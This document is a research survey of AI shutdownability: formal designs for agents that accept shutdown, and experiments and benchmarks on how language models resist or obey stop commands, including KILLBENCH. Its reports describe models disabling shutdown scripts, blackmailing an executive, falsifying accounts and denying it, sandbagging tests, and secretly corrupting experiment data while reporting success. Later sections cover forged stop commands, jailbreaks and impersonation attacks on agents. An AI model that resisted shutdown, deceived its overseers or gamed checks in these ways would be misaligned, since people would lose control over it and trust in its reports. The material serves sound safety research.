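Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes designing agents without the complete preferences that the second and third theorems require. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is an agent's whole run up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers clearing ten folders in an hour to clearing nine in an hour, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Thornley takes an agent to lack a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. People can have similar gaps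 in their preferences. For example, someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

An agent that doesn't care how long it runs has no reason to resist shutdown, even at random, if resisting means giving something up. A competent agent assigns some probability to every possible run length whatever it does, so resisting only makes a longer run more likely. Thornley's example is a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips and can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip.

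| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so it allows it. The agent can therefore have the wrong goal without resisting shutdown.

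The proof assumes that resisting shutdown always has a downside. For every act of resistance, the agent must have some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length of run and better for at least one. Resistance usually takes some effort, but the assumption fails for the stop script in the file-clearing agent's folder. Deleting the script frees space however long the run lasts, so this agent would delete it too.

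In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained such agents with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. If each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.8, the reward for a length the agent has already chosen three times is about half the reward for one it hasn't tried. The agent goes through a series of identical-looking tasks and cannot remember which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to vary the length at random and do as well as possible within each length.

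The first tests used simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tested neural networks and a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In a scenario where the model could influence a human overseer to keep itself running, training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. The later *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* tests two larger models on 500 multiple-choice problems. In each problem, delaying shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for any given run length.

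| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown, before and after training | Share of problems where delaying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

The models had trained only on choices between runs of fixed length, so the effect carried over to a new kind of problem. The result is still far from what a kill switch needs. An agent with a 30% chance of picking the delay on each of ten independent occasions would have a 97% chance of picking it at least once. Always taking the most likely answer would avoid most of this, but the models were answering written questions, and neither had a real button to disable. In a control test where delaying shutdown also improved the score for each length, the trained Qwen model favoured the delay. This matches the theory's prediction and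 shows that the problem of the stop script is not only theoretical.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality about running time makes agents perform worse. If pressing a button triples an agent's running time and lets it collect a hundred times as many coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues report that their grid agents were 11% to 18% more "useful" in new settings than agents with an ordinary reward. This result doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because their measure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the running time it chose. Thornley replies that a neutral agent works much like a person who is certain that nothing can change the time of their death. The loss might be small for the file-clearing agent, since the company can decide how long it runs, but it would be larger for a robot that has to spend effort recharging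 itself.

*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different problem, that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. It might spend its last minute preparing for work that it will almost certainly never do. The agent's preferences also don't rule out creating subagents. According to a reply posted with the later results, it would do so if that looked worthwhile for every possible length of time before shutdown. Exact copies would share its neutrality, and the agent would not give up anything to hide them, so people would probably notice. They would still have to stop the subagents, though, and four subagents could be running on four different servers.

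### Absolute priority for the stop command

If developers penalise an agent for blocking its shutdown, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. An agent that loses 1,000 points for blocking will still block when the task is worth 1,001. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) look for a design in which blocking is always the worse choice once a person wants the agent off. They treat shutdown as a special case of the kind of game described in the previous section. The agent can block its shutdown, cause it, or defer to the person.

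The "non-Archimedean utilities" of the title allow one value to outweigh any amount of another. In the simplest version, each outcome gets two scores, the first for complying with the stop command and the second for the task. The agent compares second scores only when the first scores are tied, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. An outcome scored (1, 0) therefore beats one scored (0, 1,000,000).

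This assumes that the agent can recognise what counts as blocking. The best-known difficulty with giving compliance absolute priority arises when outcomes are uncertain, because almost every action slightly changes the chance that a future stop command will get through. The file-clearing agent should then spend all its time checking the network connection to the button, since even raising that chance from 99.9999% to 99.99991% outranks clearing any number of folders. Designers can tell the agent to ignore differences below a threshold, but it may then repeatedly accept small losses of safety to get more work done, and those losses can add up.

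*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a further reason to separate safety from the task. It proves that no single reward summed over time can satisfy all five of its corrigibility criteria, which it draws from Soares and colleagues, in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, which yields 0 from then on, or rewrite its own reward, which yields more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. If clearing a folder earns at most 10 points, rewriting the reward earns more than 20 per step indefinitely, and a shutdown would forfeit all of it. The paper therefore uses separate safety objectives. However, the proof assumes the agent can change its own reward, and a company can deny it that access.

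### An agent whose main goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) makes shutdown the agent's primary goal. The agent works on its task only because it cannot reach the shutdown button, or because people promise to switch it off afterwards in return for good work. This violates Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed. Thorstad also drops that rule, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

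The idea has earlier versions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues, in which the agent shuts down immediately if it can. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson later suggested making the shutdown button accessible only to an agent that has dangerous capabilities or has completed its tasks.

Conitzer places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it and reach the shutdown button just outside. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, for example, the designers can set up a public web page that switches the agent off as soon as anyone visits it. An agent that gained such access would go straight to that page.

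A company could do something similar with the file-clearing agent by storing a shutdown key in a folder that only administrators can open. If the agent acquired administrator rights, it would use them to switch itself off. An ordinary tripwire would also halt any agent that opened the folder, but an agent trying to keep running would avoid it, whereas Conitzer's agent would look for the key.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI system, and states the four assumptions behind it:

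- Every dangerous set of abilities includes a weaker set that is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- People test a system with such weaker abilities before they build a dangerous one.
- That system leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button at once.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The last is especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. The third could fail if the agent has also learned to finish every task it receives, since it might then postpone shutdown until the task is done.

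The goal can cause harm. An agent might take drastic steps to make sure it stays off, or might discover that misbehaving is the quickest way to get a person to press the button. It could also spend so much time looking for a way to switch itself off that it does little work. If it works well for years before it finds the button, people may have come to depend on it. Conitzer presents the method as an addition to other safety measures, to catch a system that turns out more capable than its makers expected.

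### What a proof of good shutdown behaviour covers

An agent can meet all of Thornley's conditions and still do harm. Suppose the file-clearing agent reports every evening that all is well but omits the customer records, so nobody sees a reason to press the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a stricter property, shutdown instructability, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. As *Corrigibility Transformation* explains it in plain terms, the agent must shut down on request, keep people well enough informed to make the request when it would help, and ensure that the shutdown itself does no harm.

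In the model *Human Control* uses, the AI system acts, a person responds, the system decides whether to obey, it then shuts down or doesn't, and the person is better or worse off. The paper separates the decision to obey from the shutdown, and counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too.

A system solves the problem in this model if the person's expected utility is at least zero, so frequent small benefits can outweigh a rare disaster. A system that does 10 units of good 99% of the time and 500 units of harm 1% of the time has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so it passes. A company that could not survive the bad case would need a stricter test. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps people informed and obeys them, so someone still has to establish that a particular agent does so.

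### From idealised agents to trained language models

Thornley's theorems and the formal results on corrigibility concern idealised agents, which have stable preferences and choose by reasoning from beliefs about what will follow. Applying the results to a language model would require evidence that its choices fit this description. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the longer run with an average probability of 79%. By Thornley's definition, an agent that chooses at random in this way has no preference, yet the model clearly favoured the longer run. The first theorem is about reliable choices, so it doesn't cover this tendency.

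In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theory to training. They assumed that training leaves an agent with some reward function that works well in the situations it has met, and that all such functions are equally likely. They constructed new situations in which most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current models generalise from one situation to another. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection, but it is less reassuring about shutdown if, as Thorstad allows, training includes few shutdown requests for a model to learn from.

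The designs also differ in how ready they are for use on language models. Researchers have tested safe interruptibility, the corrigibility transformation and Thornley's preferences in experiments, but most of the other proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on current systems. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that reliably instilling Thornley's preferences might be as hard as aligning the agent, which would make the preferences a poor backstop. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a trainer can directly observe how long a run lasts but not whether an agent has good values. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well different safety conditions hold up in unfamiliar settings, and to try the method on agents that operate computers and websites. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any agent trajectory into a shutdown test, which researchers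 could use to check whether a trained agent still accepts being stopped halfway through ordinary work.

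## Experiments on shutdown resistance in language models

Researchers test how a language model responds to shutdown by giving it a task, letting it learn that someone intends to stop it, and recording what it does next. The results range from almost perfect obedience to blackmail in nearly every run, and the same model can obey in one experiment and resist in another. Much depends on whether the model receives a plain command to stop or has some say in whether it stops.

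### Disabling a shutdown script

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research put the shutdown mechanism inside the computer environment where the agent worked. They report that some models disabled it and continued an unfinished task. The file-clearing agent could also have disabled its stop script, which was in a folder it was clearing.

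*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it, and that the instruction's position in the prompt changed how often models interfered. Telling a model that it would never run again made sabotage modestly more common in models that already showed it. A company therefore cannot rely on a prompt instruction as its kill switch, and has to prevent the agent from accessing the shutdown script.

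### Blackmail and false accounts

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave 16 models from several companies a more elaborate scenario. Each model played "Alex", an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Its instructions told it to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle would replace it later that day with a system that had the opposite goal, and that Kyle was having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

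Five well-known models did so in 79% to 96% of runs, but the rates for all 16 models ranged from about 0% to 96%. Anthropic then removed the conflict of goals by giving the model no assigned goal and having the emails describe its successor as having the same priorities and better performance.

| Model | Blackmail with a replacement threat and a goal conflict | Blackmail with a replacement threat only |
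|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed Kyle almost only when their assigned goal was at stake, while Claude Opus 4 usually did so even when its successor would carry on the same work. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict. But a goal conflict alone led every model to leak confidential documents to a supposed competitor, at rates from 4% to 100%, even when Anthropic guaranteed that nobody would shut the models down.

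These rates do not measure how often agents blackmail people in practice, because Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave and closed off the harmless alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The experiment does show that ordinary safety training did not reliably prevent the behaviour. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%.

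Blackmail also bypasses a well-protected switch by pressuring the person who decides whether to use it. The harness could prevent blackmail in this scenario by holding each outgoing email until someone approved it.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) tested a less dramatic form of resistance. The researchers put four models in charge of a fictional company's accounts and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. In two profitable years, all four reported the figures correctly. In the third loss-making year, three models reported a false profit in four out of five runs, and the fourth did so in two out of five. Three of the models later denied having changed the data, even when the researchers confronted them with evidence. Five runs per model is a small sample, and the company's results changed along with the model's risk of dismissal, so a model might have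 invented a profit to please the board even if its own position were safe.

The same team built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written dilemmas in which an AI system can either accept shutdown or do something harmful to avoid it. The model gives two answers, one for the user to read and one that supposedly stays hidden and guides its actions. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it less than 3% of the time in both, but declined to choose in about a third of the cases.

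The format probably accounts for much of the gap, since asking for both a public and a secret answer encourages the model to make them differ. When Lu and colleagues asked for a single answer, Llama-3.1-8B chose the harmful option in 4.1% of cases, compared with 45.9% in its hidden answers. They acknowledge there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real reasoning.

### Stopping an agent during ordinary work

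Other researchers have tried to avoid scenarios that push a model towards misconduct. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) generated situations that contain no malicious instructions and always leave the agent a safe way to solve its problem. They still found harmful actions across the 21 agents they tested. They built the scenarios around five motives, one of which is resistance to shutdown or restrictions, but they counted whether the agent took a particular harmful action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data. Their rates therefore measure misconduct under the threat of shutdown, and an agent that simply ignored a stop command and kept working might not be counted.

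*ShutdownMod* measures how models respond to the shutdown command itself. It cuts off a recording of an agent working on a programming task, adds a request to stop and records the model's reply. The agent can check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its authorised operator. The study tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, a total of 63,000 tests.

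The models failed to comply with stop commands in 0.8% of tests based on software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. At a failure rate of 1.4%, a company that sent a stop command to 1,000 coding agents would still have about 14 working.

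In the first two settings, most agents that failed to comply issued the next command for their task without ever refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. The tests also cannot show that a running process would have ended, because the experimenters blocked the agents' commands and recorded only a reply. The tests would count an agent as fully compliant even if it had talked its operator out of sending the request, as Alex tried to do.

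Zhang and colleagues gave the agent more influence over the outcome. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person raises a problem, and the agent discovers from its own checks that the right solution would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. The 15 models showed self-preservation, which includes protest and delay, in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all runs, the right solution was never carried out.

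Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour varied greatly with the set-up. In *ShutdownMod*, it failed to comply with at most 1.1% of requests in each of the three settings. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, it had the highest rate of self-preservation, 64%. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most important difference for a kill switch is probably that *ShutdownMod* gives the agent an order, while Zhang and colleagues ask for its judgement. This suggests that the technician with the file-deleting agent should not ask it whether it ought to be switched off.

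A shutdown is also more likely to succeed if it goes ahead by default, as it does with a dead man's switch. When the agent had to carry out the shutdown itself, it prevented the shutdown in 82% of self-preservation cases. When the shutdown was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered, the agent prevented it in fewer than half of self-preservation cases, although self-preservation was slightly more common (35% of runs against 30%).

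The agents' own reports were unreliable. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. An operator who read only the conversation would have believed that the shutdown was under way or complete.

### Rival explanations

An agent that disables a stop script may be trying to keep itself running or to finish its task. Its instructions may not make clear which of them takes priority, or it may behave oddly because it recognises a test. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time.

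Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro in the environment that Palisade Research built. The model's written reasoning suggested that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that model, though it could still have a weak one that gives way to a clear instruction.

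Unclear instructions cannot fully explain the sabotage, because some of the models that Schlatter and his co-authors tested continued it even under stronger instructions. *ShutdownMod* also includes requests that are hard to misread, such as an order to stop now and not continue with the task. In the real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for instance, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

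Some models responded to the reason for a stop by trying to finish faster. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its budget and ordered to terminate immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Agents complied most reliably when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This result fits the explanation based on unfinished work, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

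Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether agents protect themselves or their work. They built pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but who or what would be harmed differs.

| What the agent did | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled transcripts used to train a detector of deception | 21% when the detector would monitor the agent itself | 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee |
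| Answered a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | 24% when a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
| Resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 10% when the memory held nothing that others needed | 54% when it held a free clinic's only copy of its notes |
| Resisted a cost cut | 51% when the cut would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

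The first two rows are hard to explain unless the agents have some tendency to protect themselves. The last two suggest a different motive, since the agents resisted more when other people's records were at risk, and at least as much on behalf of a tool. Apparent self-preservation can therefore be an attempt to prevent harm to somebody else, and an operator may need to hear about that harm before shutting the agent down.

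The two tendencies also respond to different changes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data, cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of runs, while cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When they made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which it cited the task fell to about 6%, and cases in which it cited its own fate did not change. Agents can give false reasons, but false reasons would be unlikely to follow the experimental changes this closely.

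A company can apply both findings by pausing an agent instead of deleting it, which also weakens the incentive to resist in the off-switch game, and by arranging for another program to take over its work. In the experiment, the milder consequence halved the share of runs in which self-preservation prevented the right step, from 24% to 12%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour barely changed no matter which of the eight pressures Zhang and colleagues reduced, so neither measure works for every model.

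Lu and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation in three small models, then strengthened or weakened it while the models wrote their answers. Harmful choices became more common when they strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it. This is evidence that the pattern influences such choices, at least when small models answer written dilemmas. Their test of different prompts is harder to interpret. A paragraph stressing the model's mission raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%, but it also included a warning that shutdown would turn the model into a "useless entity", so it appealed to survival as well as the task.

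To study awareness of being tested, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and in 55.1% of those it called real. If the model's statements reflect what drives its behaviour, tests of this kind understate the danger. However, Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, and something else may have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail.

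Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of awareness of being tested by telling agents that they were in an evaluation. Self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. *ShutdownMod* includes tests based on real developers' sessions, which other language models judged about as likely to be evaluations as transcripts from actual use. Agents still sometimes failed to stop in these tests, at a rate between those on the two benchmarks that were easier to recognise as evaluations. Awareness of being tested may change how often models resist, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they do.

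### System cards and newer models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, including in system cards, the documents that describe a developer's tests of a new model, for later Claude models. Some of these researchers work for Anthropic, so this is largely the developer's own account. Better results on a published scenario also don't show how a model would act in one its developer has not seen.

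Lynch and colleagues therefore searched for new failures in 14 recent models. They ran one scenario on 12 of them, in which an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment that would alter a model's training, and the project leader has overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run, it reasoned that the team would probably restart the job if it cancelled the job openly. Instead, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, let the job run for three hours and reported a routine success. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data.

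The project leader in this case had control over the job but false information about it, like an operator who wrongly thinks a stop has worked. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly, in one run, though most intervened openly at least some of the time. Lynch and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a few others. Whether the model recognized the test again explains little. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not.

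Newer models have not improved uniformly. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of self-preservation, 4%, against 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 was also among the lowest, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same series, reached 61%. That figure may overstate Haiku's self-preservation, because in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, who by design never replied. A real supervisor could answer "yes, shut down", although the delay would still do damage if the agent had left a harmful process running.

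### Agents that stop for a stranger

An agent can also be too willing to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher took over an agent called Ash by copying its owner's display name. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name as proof of identity.

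According to Perez, Ash then deleted its files and handed over administrative access. It is less clear whether Ash also shut down. Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the requests that Ash complied with, but in a caption they describe it only as preparing one. Storing the owner's permanent user number in Ash's instructions would have blocked this attack on Discord, but this fix would be harder to apply across several services that identify people in different ways.

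Stop commands from strangers can also spread between agents. Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash tried, and also sent the document to other agents without being asked.

*ShutdownMod* shows that it is difficult for a model to obey only its operator when it cannot check who is speaking. In one experiment, agents received genuine stop requests during command-line tasks, with and without the signature check. In another, without the check, the stop request was hidden in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. An agent should ignore such a request because anyone able to edit the file or database could have put it there.

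| Model | Failed to obey a genuine stop, with signature check | Failed to obey a genuine stop, without signature check | Obeyed a stop hidden in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
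| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the signature check, the models that obeyed their operator most reliably tended to be the easiest for a stranger to stop. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost every hidden request but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request. Some of what looks like shutdown resistance is therefore reasonable caution about an unverified message. The check helped less with Qwen, which often called genuine requests suspicious but rarely used the check to verify them.

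Even after a stop command is verified, the model still has to carry it out, and it may be unable to do so even if it agrees. Ash named a researcher in a public post without permission, and the researcher pressed it into promising to leave the Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it because it could not block messages or halt its own processing. A harness that checks the signature and then ends the process itself does not depend on the model's agreement or help.

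## KILLBENCH: can an outsider stop a harmful agent with a message?

An agent that stops for any stranger is a security problem for its owner, but strangers sometimes have good reason to want an agent stopped. For example, someone might send an agent to a university's website to copy every staff member's name, email address and phone number. The university doesn't know who runs the agent and cannot reach its harness. It controls only the text on its own pages. KILLBENCH, a benchmark by Lee, Kim and Park for such cases, tests whether a message in a web page can make a harmful agent abandon its task.

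### Internal and external kill switches

An internal kill switch works through something the agent's operator or the model's developer controls, such as the weights, the model service, the harness or the credentials. An external kill switch uses only signals that reach the agent from outside, so anyone who can write something the agent will read can use it.

An external signal may never reach the model, or the model may read it and carry on. The blogger Aphyr ran into the first problem when trying to keep Anthropic's model Claude away with a string of characters that made it end a conversation. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, and the string had no effect unless Aphyr formatted it as code. KILLBENCH avoids this problem by placing its signal in the second page the agent opens, so it measures only how agents respond to a signal they have received.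 Its rates are therefore upper bounds on how often the same signal would work on the open web.

### The prompts, agents and signals

The benchmark contains 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios. Five scenarios (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from an earlier benchmark, SafeArena, and have 50 prompts each. Lee, Kim and Park added three more, with 100 prompts each, in which the agent collects personal information, writes divisive content based on news articles, or probes an online shop for security holes. Every prompt uses one of ten jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse, such as presenting the request as a translation exercise. The researchers kept only prompts that had worked on GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They used 250 harmless tasks as a control.

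KILLBENCH tested four kinds of agent. The first is an ordinary web agent with a harmful prompt. The second also has standing instructions from its operator to treat web pages purely as data and ignore any request to stop. The third is multimodal, so it takes in images as well as text. These three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The fourth ran on an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5, which had been stripped of its safety training.

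| Signal | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Forged command | A message that imitates an order from the system running the agent |
| Legal notice | A ban on automated visitors that cites computer-misuse laws |
| Nonsense string | Apparently random characters that a computer search found to make another model refuse |
| AutoGuard | A message that a language model wrote and improved by trial and error |

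*AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent* (Lee and Park, 2025) introduced AutoGuard, a method in which one language model writes a message, tries it on a harmful agent and revises it if the agent carries on. For KILLBENCH, the researchers collected 100 candidate messages in this way, ran them against five other models for 500 rounds, and kept the one with the best record.

### What counts as a halt

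The kill-switch rate is the share of runs in which the agent refuses to continue when it reads the signal, or one step later, and does not resume. The harness allows several retries, so an agent that refuses once and then goes back to clicking links does not count as having halted. The non-halt rate is the share of runs in which the agent carries on, whether or not it succeeds in doing harm. In the remaining runs, the agent either halts later or refuses the task before seeing the signal.

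Early refusals make the kill-switch rate hard to compare between models, because a signal cannot stop an agent that has already stopped. The conditional rate leaves them out:

conditional rate = halts ÷ (all runs − early refusals)

With the forged command, the ordinary agent running on GPT-5.2 refused early in 138 of 550 runs, halted at the signal in 398 and carried on in 14. This gives

kill-switch rate = 398 ÷ 550 = 72.4%

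conditional rate = 398 ÷ (550 − 138) = 96.6%

non-halt rate = 14 ÷ 550 = 2.5%.

Grok-4.3 had a higher kill-switch rate, 84.7%, but a lower conditional rate, 89.4%. The signal was more effective on GPT-5.2, which also refused more of the harmful tasks without prompting.

A language model judged which steps were refusals. Its agreement with a human annotator on a sample of 100 steps was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

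### Which agents stopped

The table gives the average conditional rate for each signal. The first three columns are averages across the four models, and the last covers the uncensored model.

| Signal | Ordinary agent | Told to ignore stop signals | Multimodal agent | Uncensored agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged command | 63% | 8% | 71% | 36% |
| AutoGuard | 57% | 16% | 70% | 39% |
| Legal notice | 30% | 7% | 37% | 0.2% |
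| Nonsense string | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0% |

The operator's standing instructions protected agents from the two best signals better than removing safety training did. Both signals work largely because models follow instructions, and the uncensored model still does. The legal notice stopped almost none of the uncensored model's runs, perhaps because a notice works only on a model that has some tendency to respect the law. The comparison is rough because the uncensored agent runs on a different model from the others.

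The averages also conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Forged command, ordinary agent | Forged command, told to ignore it | AutoGuard, ordinary agent | AutoGuard, told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 20% | 83% | 19% |
| Grok-4.3 | 89% | 6% | 74% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6 | 45% | 4% | 48% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 | 20% | 0.4% | 22% | 1% |

The university cannot tell which model a visiting agent uses, so it cannot know whether its message will stop nearly every run or about one in five. Anyone planning to misuse an agent can pick the model that responds least to such messages. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are open-weight models, which an operator can run without the developer's involvement.

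AutoGuard's success also depended on the task. It halted the uncensored agent in 217 runs, 203 of them in the three scenarios that Lee, Kim and Park had added. It halted the agent in only 14 of the 250 SafeArena runs. Lee and Park had developed the method on the same three kinds of task, so it may suit those tasks better than others, even though the test prompts differed from those used to choose the message.

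The nonsense string did badly for the more basic reason that the search that produced it needs access to the weights of the target model, and an outsider doesn't even know which model that is. Even on the model and in the setting it was designed for, the string had a kill-switch rate of only about 14%.

### The cost to harmless agents

All of the signals also stopped agents doing harmless tasks, largely because of how the signals were worded. The legal notice bars all automated visitors, the forged command cancels whatever the agent is doing, and the AutoGuard message applies to every task. A more selective message would apply only to harmful tasks, but the agent would have to judge whether its task was harmful, and the jailbreak in its prompt is designed to distort that judgement.

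Lee and Park had run into the same problem with the first version of AutoGuard. When they put its messages on the sites of WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 13.1% to 4.4%. A milder wording prevented most of this loss but stopped harmful agents less often, with a drop of more than 10% on three models. The paper's abstract reports a defence success rate above 80% and no significant loss of performance for harmless agents. The first result comes from the original wording and the second from the milder one, so a website owner cannot expect both from the same message.

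The harm also depends on what share of the visiting agents are harmful. Suppose 1,000 agents open a page, ten of them harmful, and the signal halts half of each group. It stops five harmful agents and 495 harmless ones, or 99 harmless agents for every harmful one. If half the visitors were harmful, it would stop one harmless agent for every harmful one. Lee and Park therefore suggest placing the message only on sensitive pages, such as staff directories and administrators' pages. This would help the university, although an assistant looking up a professor's office hours in the directory would still fail.

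### A public stop signal as a tool for disruption

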